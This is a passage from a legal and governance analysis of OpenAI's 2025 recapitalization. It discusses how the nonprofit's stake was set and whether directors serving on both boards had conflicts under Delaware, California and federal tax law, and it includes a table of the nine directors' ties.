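# Conflicted directors and procedural fairness in OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

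## What changed in October 2025 and who was on each side

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) is a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. From 2019, the nonprofit ran its commercial business through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025, it exchanged its financial rights in that subsidiary for 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC), and a right to more shares later. This was a recapitalization, meaning that the claims on the business changed but the business stayed where it was. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation at the same time.

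The nonprofit's directors approved the terms, and all but one of them were also going to be directors of the PBC. So almost all of the people who decided how much of the company the charity would own were about to run that company for the stockholders who would own the rest. Whether they could negotiate a fair deal for the charity depends partly on what it gave up and who received it, so this account starts with the 2019 arrangement.

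### The capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

The nonprofit at first relied on donations, including $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than they expected to raise from donors. They therefore set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP (later a limited liability company), that could take investors' money.

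Each investor in the partnership bought a claim on profits up to a ceiling, called the profit cap, rather than ordinary shares. Any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. When OpenAI (2019) announced the arrangement, it set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor individually and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

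The nonprofit had a claim to the residual, meaning everything above the caps, and a separate capped stake of its own. It received the capped stake in 2019 in return for assets it transferred to the partnership, at a value based on an independent appraisal, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI never published the size of that stake, so Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) uses a figure of about 2% that Reuters reported in November 2023. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, and it is critical of the restructuring. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a right to roughly 49% of profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27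 percent stake*.

The nonprofit's residual might have been worth nothing if OpenAI became merely a big company, or an enormous sum if it succeeded as its founders hoped. In 2019 they expected success to create orders of magnitude more value than the partnership would owe its investors and staff. But the residual may have been worth less than the 100-fold cap suggests. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collected those reports. A cap growing at that rate doubles in about four years, and each increase reduces what the nonprofit would otherwise collect.

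The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stake.

### From the December 2024 plan to the closing

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to be able to sell ordinary shares. It later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of its recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing it soon. The plan to restructure then changed considerably over ten months.

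- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI announced that it would turn the for-profit into a PBC, which would run the business without the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit would get shares at a "fair valuation" set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The following month the Financial Times reported that the stake under discussion was worth about $30 billion.
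- **5 May 2025.** The board decided that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the profit caps would go. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the replacement to employees as "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".
- **11 September 2025.** The nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, wrote board chair Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*. By then OpenAI also had a non-binding agreement with Microsoft.
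- **28 October 2025.** The recapitalization closed. California's attorney general had signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit the day before, and Delaware's attorney general announced on the day that she would not object. The stake was now worth about $130 billion, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, told the public.

The jump from $30 billion to $130 billion needs some care, because two things moved at once. Not For Private Gain compares the $30 billion with the two valuations of OpenAI then in circulation, $157 billion from October 2024 and a reported $340 billion for a round still being raised. That makes the early figure somewhere between 9% and 19% of the company. Apply those percentages to a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was by the closing, and the result is roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. So a large part of the rise came from OpenAI growing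 more valuable while the talks went on, and the rest came from a bigger share for the charity. (The $30 billion was a press report. OpenAI never announced it as an offer.)

### What each party received

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at closing. The dollar values below apply the percentages to the $500 billion valuation.

| Holder | Share of the PBC | Approximate value | Claim under the old structure |
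| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion | A capped stake, reportedly about 2%, and everything above all the caps |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | Reportedly about 49% of profits, up to its cap |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | Shares of profit, up to their caps |

The other investors include venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Everyone in the table now owns stock that rises in value in proportion to the company's value, with no cap.

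The company they own is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the stockholders' interests against that purpose and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company's stated purpose is the same as the nonprofit's mission. Both attorneys general secured a condition that its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

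The nonprofit controls the PBC through its Class N shares, a separate class of stock that only it holds, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the 2025 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (the MOU), the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as the nonprofit keeps those shares, and it can also remove directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for actions that include changing its stated mission, selling its material assets and issuing more Class N stock. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

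The charity's Class N shares would let it appoint the PBC's board whether it held 15% of the ordinary stock or 40%. The percentage mainly determines how much money the charity has for its purposes. Keeping control therefore doesn't show that the nonprofit received a fair stake, and someone who considers the Class N shares a real achievement can still think 26% is too low.

The last piece is the warrant, a contractual right to receive shares in the future, usually by buying them at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI says this one runs for 15 years and gives the nonprofit shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold by then. The further the price is above that mark at expiry, the more shares the nonprofit gets. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not given the number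 of shares, so readers can't tell from the published terms how much the nonprofit would receive.

The New York Times obtained the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 and reported that the nonprofit ended that year with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, figures repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the equity stake at close to $200 billion. None of these figures comes from a stock-market price. OpenAI first filed paperwork for a public listing, confidentially, only in June 2026 (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

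### Who gained when the nonprofit got less

OpenAI's recapitalization divided up a company among parties that all already had claims in it. The old for-profit was the nonprofit's own subsidiary, and there was no outside buyer for the nonprofit's directors to negotiate against, as there is when a charity sells a hospital. At a valuation of $500 billion, each percentage point of the company was worth $5 billion, and each point the nonprofit did not get went to Microsoft, employees or other investors.

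The nonprofit also exchanged its right to whatever remained after the profit caps were filled for a 26% shareholding, so the percentages alone are not enough to judge the bargain. As a made-up example, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion, ignoring the nonprofit's small capped stake, the warrant and any later dilution. If the company paid out $500 billion over its life, the old residual right would give the nonprofit nothing, while the shares would give it $130 billion. If the company paid out $3 trillion, the residual right would give it $2 trillion and the shares only $780 billion. In general, with total caps of *C* and total payouts of *V*, the residual right is worth *V* − *C* once the caps are full, and the shares are worth 0.26*V*. The nonprofit is therefore better off with the shares when *V* is below about 1.35 times *C*, and with the old right when *V* is above that.

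The nonprofit gave up much of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and in return it got a large holding whose value doesn't depend on that outcome. Taylor presented this as an advantage, since the charity now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is a fair point if the money is useful early. But whether 26% plus the warrant was enough depends on the actual caps, which OpenAI has not published, and on how likely OpenAI was to exceed them. Not For Private Gain takes much the same view, welcoming a new package that matches the expected value of the old rights but regarding anything less as a loss for the public.

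Investors and employees made the opposite trade, giving up a structure that paid them first in return for unlimited upside. Microsoft went from a reported 49% of profits, subject to a cap, to an uncapped stake of about 27%. Fortune reported that under the same agreement Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, gave up its exclusive position as cloud provider, and got a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Because the 27% was one term among several, it isn't enough to judge how well Microsoft did.

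OpenAI's answer to the complaint that one side's gain was the other's loss is that ordinary shares let the company raise far more capital, which makes the company, and so the charity's 26%, more valuable. Altman told employees that the change was "not a sale". The prospect of raising more capital is a good reason to recapitalize if OpenAI was right about what investors would accept. It helps much less in choosing between 20%, 26% and 35% for the charity, because investors get ordinary shares at any of those splits. It does suggest a ceiling on the charity's stake, because Microsoft and the recent investors had leverage of their own and could have held out against a split that left them too little.

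The nonprofit's beneficiaries were the only party in the table that could not look after their own interests, because they are "all of humanity", in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware law makes the state's attorney general their representative, but the charity's directors do the bargaining.

OpenAI's 2019 rules anticipated a version of this problem. They allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The rules did not cover directors who sat on two boards, and in 2019 they hardly needed to, because the nonprofit's own board controlled the partnership. The recapitalization added a second board that had its own stockholders to consider, and every nonprofit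 director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was to sit on it. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously.

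## What the law requires when a charity's directors have a conflict

Delaware law allows a charity's directors to approve a deal in which they have a conflict of interest. The conflict changes how closely a judge will examine the deal if someone challenges it, and which side has to prove its case. So the nonprofit's directors did nothing unlawful merely by voting for the recapitalization when nearly all of them were about to join the PBC's board. But their vote is weaker evidence of a fair bargain than a vote by directors without those ties, so other safeguards have to provide more of the assurance that the deal was fair.

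### Entire fairness

Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists care and loyalty as a Delaware director's core duties. Directors meet the duty of care by informing themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty by putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), says a charity's directors owe these duties to the charity in light of its charitable purposes. When voting for the nonprofit, a director on both boards therefore had to consider what was good for the charity, even if the PBC's investors would have preferred something else.

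Under the business judgment rule, judges normally presume that directors were faithful to their duties, and they won't weigh the merits of a deal unless a challenger overcomes that presumption. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's advice, if the expert was chosen with reasonable care.

The Delaware Supreme Court called entire fairness the highest standard of review in corporate law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Under this standard, the defendants have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. These cases depend on detailed facts, so judges often can't dismiss them early, and defendants face an expensive lawsuit even if they would eventually win.

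The classic statement of the test comes from *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other stockholders at $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal that found the purchase would be a good investment at any price up to $24. UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the deal failed the test, and noted that the result could have been entirely different if independent UOP directors had negotiated with Signal.

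The court divided fairness into two halves:

- Fair dealing covers when the deal happened, who started it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what the directors knew, and how the directors and stockholders came to approve it.
- Fair price covers the economics, including assets, earnings, market value and future prospects.

A judge considers fair dealing and fair price together. *Weinberger* shows why directors who serve on both boards are a problem even if they are honest and own no stock. They know things about one side's position that would help the other side, and they have a duty to both.

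### Oberly v. Kirby

*Weinberger* was about an ordinary company. The leading case involving a charity is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's attorney general challenged a share swap by the Kirby family's foundation.

The foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, a company the family also ran, and those shares made up 80% of its assets. A federal tax rule gave the foundation until 1986 to sell nearly all of them or pay an extra tax. Alleghany held a large amount of American Express stock, and it could avoid capital gains tax by trading that stock for the foundation's shares. In 1985 the foundation traded 1,118,826 Alleghany shares, worth roughly $86 million, for 2,062,940 American Express shares.

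All four of the foundation's directors had a conflict. Fred Kirby was both president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany, and Allan Kirby was a director of both. Their two sisters had no role at Alleghany, but like their brothers they owned large blocks of its stock. Fred conceded the conflict, but his three siblings argued that neither brother was an interested director, because both had stayed away when Alleghany's board voted and had not negotiated for either side. The court called those facts legally irrelevant. Staying out of Alleghany's vote protected Alleghany's stockholders, but the brothers had voted as directors of the foundation, where they could favor Alleghany at the charity's expense. Having an outside lawyer negotiate for the foundation didn't remove the conflict either, because the foundation's board still had the power to accept or reject the result.

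By the same reasoning, a dual director's stepping aside at the PBC would not protect OpenAI's charity if that director still voted at the nonprofit.

The foundation's process was less thorough than is usual for a large corporate deal. Fred Kirby considered hiring an investment banker but gave the job to the foundation's longtime attorney, Harry Weyher, who had no authority to look for other buyers. Alleghany hired Merrill Lynch. Merrill wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, and Weyher wanted a premium because Alleghany stood to save so much tax. After more than a month, they settled on market prices. Merrill gave an opinion that the deal was fair to Alleghany, but the foundation never got a fairness opinion of its own.

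The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which bans almost all self-dealing by trustees. The justices refused, reasoning that someone who sets up a charity as a corporation chooses the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that a conflicted deal can still be good for a charity. They required approval by "some neutral decision-making body", which could be a committee of independent directors or a court. All four directors had a conflict, so no such committee was possible. A court therefore had to review the deal under the entire fairness standard, with the burden of proof on the directors.

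The directors won, helped by the attorney general's own evidence. The court found that Weyher had bargained hard and that the foundation had good reasons not to look elsewhere, because its other options all meant selling at a discount. The justices compared the swap with the next best alternative and held that any higher price had to be fair. They also rejected the argument that the foundation deserved part of Alleghany's $26 million tax saving. A fairness opinion would have cost a lot and wouldn't have changed the conclusion, so the directors were not wrong to do without one.

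*Oberly* somewhat helps OpenAI's board because it does not automatically entitle a charity to a share of the gains that a deal creates for the other side. The nonprofit therefore could not demand extra stock simply because the recapitalization made OpenAI easier to finance. It would have to show that the new package was worth less than the nonprofit's best alternative.

But the Kirby directors won on unusual facts. Alleghany and American Express both had public market prices, and the foundation was under pressure to sell because of tax law. OpenAI's residual profit right had never traded, and no law required the nonprofit to give it up. OpenAI could answer that keeping the old structure would have cost it funding and so made the residual right worth less. That may well be true, but judging how much less takes a difficult valuation, which the Kirby directors didn't need. The court's reason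 for excusing the missing fairness opinion therefore doesn't apply to OpenAI.

The justices also warned in a footnote that even when independent directors approve a charity's deal, a court should review the approval more closely than it would for an ordinary company, because a charity's directors have a special duty to protect its purpose and assets. The justices did not decide how much closer that review should be.

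### How ordinary companies regain deference

Companies often want to do deals that would trigger entire fairness review, particularly deals with a controlling stockholder, so their lawyers found two ways to restore a judge's trust. A special committee of disinterested directors can negotiate for the company, or the stockholders who have no stake in the other side can vote on the deal.

Until 2014 either device only shifted the burden of proof, so that the challenger had to show the deal was unfair. Then came *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, in which a company controlled by the investor Ronald Perelman bought the 57% of M&F Worldwide that it didn't already own. The Delaware Supreme Court held that using both devices together would bring back the business judgment rule, if the deal met six conditions, which the Delaware Supreme Court quoted in *Rutledge*:

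1. The controlling stockholder makes the deal conditional on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority stockholders.
2. The committee is independent.
3. The committee can choose its own advisers and can "say no definitively".
4. The committee takes proper care in negotiating a fair price.
5. The minority stockholders have the information they need when they vote.
6. Nobody coerces them.

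A committee can negotiate terms and collect information that thousands of stockholders could never handle, but its members may be too friendly with the people they are negotiating with. Stockholders can't negotiate, but their own money is at stake, and they can vote down a deal that a weak committee accepted. In 2024 the court extended the requirement for both a committee and a stockholder vote to every deal in which a controlling stockholder gets a benefit that the others don't.

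These conditions apply to OpenAI only by analogy. The controlling party in the old structure was the nonprofit itself, so rules that restrain controlling stockholders would, if anything, protect the other investors from the charity. The worry about the recapitalization is that the charity's directors had ties to the other side. Still, the *M&F Worldwide* conditions describe well what it takes to imitate arm's length bargaining when the parties aren't independent.

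### The 2025 amendments and the missing vote

Delaware relaxed these rules seven months before the recapitalization closed. Section 144 of its General Corporation Law had provided only that a deal was not "void or voidable" solely because an interested director took part in approving it, as Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains. Under the amended section, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025, a court can't award damages or other remedies against directors because of the conflict if the deal meets the section's conditions. The amendment created several safe harbors, whereas the court in *Weinberger* had declared that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties.

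For most deals with a controlling stockholder, a committee or a stockholder vote is now enough, and a company needs both only when the controller is taking it private. The amended section also covers deals between a corporation and another company that shares a director with it, which is the part closest to OpenAI's situation. Such a deal is safe if it meets any one of these conditions under the Delaware Code:

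- A majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors must approve or recommend the deal, and the board must have determined that each of them is disinterested.
- A majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders favor it, in an informed and uncoerced vote.
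- It is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

A stockholder of Clearway Energy soon challenged the amendments. He claimed that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an interest in an Idaho wind project. A committee approved the deal, which closed at $117 million, but minority stockholders didn't vote on it. He also argued that the new section unconstitutionally stripped Delaware's Court of Chancery of its powers. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge*, including their application to deals that predated them. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims that directors had breached their duties, and that the legislature was free to change the rules for judging those claims. They didn't consider how those rules work for a charity.

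In 1991 the *Oberly* court said that section 144 did not directly apply to a nonstock corporation (one without shares), so it borrowed the section's standards instead. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB341* of 2009–2010 later revised the rules for nonstock corporations. The current Delaware Code applies most of the corporation law to them, with "members" in place of "stockholders". But for nonprofit corporations, it excludes the part of section 144 that lets a stockholder vote protect a conflicted deal.

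So a charity can use disinterested directors or prove that the deal was fair, but it can't use a stockholder vote. The first option was difficult for the nonprofit because a committee needs two disinterested directors, and Zico Kolter was the only director not joining the PBC's board. One disinterested director's vote wouldn't have been enough under the older case law either. In *Cummings v. Eden* (2018), a Delaware decision summarized by the law firm Morris James, such a vote kept a deal from being void, but entire fairness still applied because the other directors were interested.

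The nonprofit could argue that a seat on the PBC's board doesn't necessarily disqualify a director. The statute counts a director as disinterested unless he or she is a party to the deal, has a material interest in it, or has a material relationship with someone who does. For a director, "material" means likely to impair his or her objectivity, and an unpaid seat on the board of a company with the same mission arguably doesn't do that.

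*Oberly* weighs against the argument because the court thought the brothers' seats on Alleghany's board could have given them a motive to favor it. But both brothers also owned a lot of Alleghany stock, so the case doesn't settle the question for a director with no money at stake. I think the argument is plausible for some directors and much weaker for anyone whose income or wealth depends on the PBC. Either way, a judge could disagree with the board about who was disinterested.

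A board with too few independent members can also appoint new ones and form a committee from them. That takes time, and the new members would owe their seats to the people whose deal they were reviewing. But it would have been a realistic option for a charity negotiating over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The lack of a vote is harder to fix, because humanity as a whole can't vote on whether 26% is enough. *Oberly* gives the beneficiaries' role to the state attorney general, who can ask a court to review a conflicted deal. An attorney general who does nothing effectively ratifies the deal on their behalf. Delaware's attorney general complained in that case that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that the law gives that official the job, and that even a total ban on conflicted deals would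 need someone to enforce it.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because oversight by an attorney general is a weak replacement for a stockholder vote. A vote protects no one unless stockholders know the facts and approve the deal, whereas an attorney general can ratify a charity's deal by staying silent, perhaps because the office is short of staff or because suing a very rich opponent is expensive.

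It's also unclear how much of *Oberly*'s closer review of charity committees still applies after the 2025 amendments. The new section still allows lawsuits over deals that the board didn't approve in compliance with the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Under *Oberly*, directors had no power to approve a deal that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets. An attorney general can therefore probably still challenge some deals that a proper committee accepted.

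### California's test

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has a stricter rule for deals in which a charity's director has a money interest. The California Code's *Corporations Code Section 5233* defines self-dealing as a transaction in which a director has a "material financial interest" and which doesn't qualify for one of its exceptions. The exception that boards usually aim for has four parts, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*:

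1. The charity made the deal for its own benefit.
2. The deal was fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
3. A majority of all directors in office approved it beforehand, in good faith and knowing the material facts, without counting the interested directors' votes.
4. The board reasonably investigated and concluded that the charity could not have obtained "a more advantageous arrangement with reasonable effort", or this was in fact the case.

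The last part is more demanding than *Oberly*, under which a price is fair if it beats the next best alternative. Under section 5233, beating the alternative isn't enough if the charity could have got more with reasonable effort. To use invented numbers, suppose the nonprofit's old rights were worth the same as 20% of the PBC, and the investors would have agreed to 30% if pressed. A 26% stake would then pass *Oberly*'s test on price but fail California's. The blog suggests that boards gather prices or bids from people with no connection to a director. This is practical when a charity is renting an office, but much harder when it is exchanging a unique claim on an AI company.

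California's voting requirement also works differently from Delaware's. If most directors have a financial interest, the others can't form a majority of the board. The California Code lets a committee stand in for the board only in limited circumstances, so the committee that Delaware requires when most directors are conflicted usually won't work in California. Such a board would need approval from the attorney general or a court, either before or after the deal.

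A director who merely sits on both boards falls under California's *Corporations Code section 5234*, not the stricter section 5233. Under section 5234, the shared directorship is not grounds for challenging the deal if the board knows about it and approves the deal in good faith with enough votes from the remaining directors, or if the deal was just and reasonable to the charity. Only one OpenAI nonprofit director was not on both boards, so the nonprofit would have had to rely on the deal being just and reasonable. California law's treatment of a dual director therefore depends heavily on whether that director also had a financial stake.

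### The federal presumption

Federal tax law has a simpler procedure. Section 4958 of the tax code imposes a heavy tax on insiders who receive more from a public charity than they give it in return. Insiders here means people with substantial influence over the charity, such as directors and top executives, along with their families and companies they control. Treasury Regulation 53.4958-6 lets a charity create a presumption that it paid a reasonable amount, or exchanged property at fair market value, by taking three steps:

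1. A board or committee made up entirely of people without a conflict approves the transaction in advance.
2. That body obtains and relies on suitable comparison data. For property, this can include current independent appraisals or offers from competitive bidding.
3. It records the reasons for its decision at the time, which in practice means by its next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later.

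The presumption is rebuttable, so the Internal Revenue Service can still challenge the price if it finds strong enough evidence against the comparison data. A charity that skips the steps loses the presumption but doesn't break the law by doing so.

The regulation wouldn't fit the recapitalization as a whole very well, because most of the investors and employees who received shares probably weren't insiders of the nonprofit. But its steps are a useful minimum standard. The government expects an ordinary charity to follow them when setting its chief executive's salary, and it would be odd to expect less care over an exchange worth $130 billion.

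### Which rules bind the nonprofit

Delaware's rules apply because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs the relationship between the corporation and its directors. The duties of care and loyalty, *Oberly* and the amended section 144 therefore bind the nonprofit's board. *M&F Worldwide* is only a point of comparison, for the reasons above.

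California's attorney general claims that charities from other states that do business in California must follow its nonprofit law, including section 5233. The claim is contested, and the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Foreign Corporations and the Application of California Nonprofit Laws* notes that the statute behind it has another plausible reading. *Busy Bees and Busybodies* (2012), a law review article, describes California trying more broadly to apply its own corporate law to companies formed elsewhere, against the view of most practitioners. Section 2116 of California's own code, quoted in a JD Supra commentary, gives the attorney general little support, because it makes directors of out-of-state corporations liable for breaches of duty under the law of the state of incorporation.

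It's uncertain whether a court would hold the nonprofit's directors to section 5233. But OpenAI needed to satisfy California's attorney general anyway, and an official who believes the section applies has some leverage even if a judge might eventually disagree.

The federal tax on excess benefits applies to public charities in every state, but only to dealings with insiders. The presumption itself is optional.

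### A checklist for the recapitalization

Together these tests suggest eight things to look for in a conflicted charity deal, though no single law requires all of them. The Kirby foundation had no independent directors, no banker and no search for other buyers, and its deal still passed. But when a step is missing, the others matter more, and so does direct proof that the price was fair.

1. Every director disclosed any financial stake in the deal and any duty to another party, and the board knew about them before it voted.
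2. Directors without a conflict made the decision. Under Delaware's amended section 144, a board with a conflicted majority needs at least two of them.
3. Someone independent of the other side negotiated for the charity, with real power to refuse the deal.
4. The charity's decision-makers chose their own financial and legal advisers.
5. They had a valuation of what the charity was giving up as well as what it was getting, and they knew any important facts about value that the dual directors knew.
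6. They compared the terms with realistic alternatives, including keeping the old rights, and made a reasonable effort to get something better. Offers from unconnected buyers would be the best evidence, if there was any way to obtain them.
7. An attorney general or a court examined the terms, since the charity's beneficiaries couldn't vote.
8. The charity recorded its reasons when it made the decision, in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

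## Which directors had conflicts, and of what kind

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit's board had nine directors, eight of whom were about to join the PBC's board. That overlap is the most visible conflict in the deal. A few of the nine also had a job, a company or investments that depended on OpenAI's business, and those ties could affect their judgment in different ways.

### Four kinds of conflict

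The most useful question about any tie is whether the director would gain from the charity getting a smaller stake, or only from the deal going through.

A director with personal equity in OpenAI gains if the nonprofit's stake is smaller. The nonprofit's 26% stake left 74% for the other shareholders. If one percentage point moved from the nonprofit to them in proportion to their stakes, each of their holdings would grow by about 1.4%. Someone with $10 million of stock would gain roughly $135,000.

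A director who works for OpenAI depends on it for pay and position. A chief executive also benefits once the deal closes, because the company becomes easier to finance whatever percentage of it the charity gets.

Outside business with OpenAI works much the same way. A customer or supplier doesn't gain if the charity receives 20% instead of 26%. But a supplier sells more to a well-funded OpenAI, and executives at both customers and suppliers have reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Wanting the deal to close is still a conflict, because a negotiator who is unwilling to lose a deal will accept worse terms.

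A director who serves on both boards can have a conflict without any personal financial stake. The director should get the nonprofit as good a deal as possible, but also has to consider the PBC's other stockholders, who would own more if the nonprofit owned less.

The differences matter legally too, because California's stricter rule on self-dealing applies only to directors with a financial stake.

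### The nine directors who approved the terms

OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously, but its account gives no date for the vote. The best evidence of who took part is the list of directors on OpenAI's website on the day of the closing, which the newsletter Obsolete quoted. The list has nine names, including Larry Summers, who has since left the board.

The evidence about directors' outside business interests comes mostly from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, relying partly on *The OpenAI Files*, a project by two watchdog groups. There is little dispute about which director runs which company, but people disagree about whether these ties matter.

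Altman has the most ties. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but in May 2026 he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought over the company's conversion. Bloomberg did not give the size of the indirect stake.

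Altman's other investments may matter more. He holds more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to a court document described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that seems to be in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, puts his Helion stake at about $1.7 billion. It also alleges that Altman and Adam D'Angelo both own part of the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. The contract was signed too late to be a conflict in itself, but any director who owned part of Cerebras and expected a large order would have had a reason to want OpenAI well funded.

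| Director | Duty to both entities | Employment | Outside business | Equity in OpenAI | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive | Over $2 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI | Indirect, through Y Combinator | OpenAI; Reuters; Bloomberg |
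| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | No | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; alleged stake in Cerebras | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain; *OpenAI Report Card* |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No | None listed | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |
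| Paul Nakasone, retired US Army general | Yes | No | None listed | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |
| Nicole Seligman, former Sony executive | Yes | No | None listed | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Yes | No | None listed | None listed | Obsolete |
| Zico Kolter | No, only a non-voting observer at the PBC | No | None listed | None listed | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |

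"None listed" means the sources in that row mention no such tie, so there may still have been one. If the nonprofit kept its 2019 rule that only a minority of directors could hold equity stakes, at least five of the nine had none.

The business ties also vary in strength. Taylor and D'Angelo run companies that buy from OpenAI, while Ogunlesi's firm invests in the kind of infrastructure that AI companies need. A director whose company is a customer can still oppose OpenAI's managers. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the recapitalization closed, the host pointed out that D'Angelo voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and that Poe, his company's chatbot platform, seems to be doing fine.

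Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, explained that directors usually disclose potential conflicts and, if the other directors think it necessary, step aside from the decision. He didn't know whether any OpenAI director had done so. The unanimous vote doesn't settle this, because "unanimous" could mean all nine directors or only those who took part. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' potential conflicts, along with documents going back to 2015.

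Fidji Simo sat on the nonprofit's board while it was pursuing the restructuring, then left to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications. She wasn't on the board when the restructuring closed, but a director who hopes for a job at a company has a conflict before the job starts. How serious her conflict was depends on when she began discussing the position and how settled the restructuring's terms were by then.

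*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the trial vetoing some candidates and approving others when OpenAI replaced most of its board in 2023. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he thought the board needed maturity more than safety expertise. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones.

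Microsoft was on the other side of the 2025 deal, and its CEO, Satya Nadella, had earlier approved OpenAI directors. An ordinary company wouldn't let a counterparty screen the people who would later negotiate against it. The approval came two years before the deal and gave no director a financial interest in it, but a court might reasonably want to know which directors Nadella had approved and whether they had kept up any relationship with Microsoft.

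### Who counts as independent

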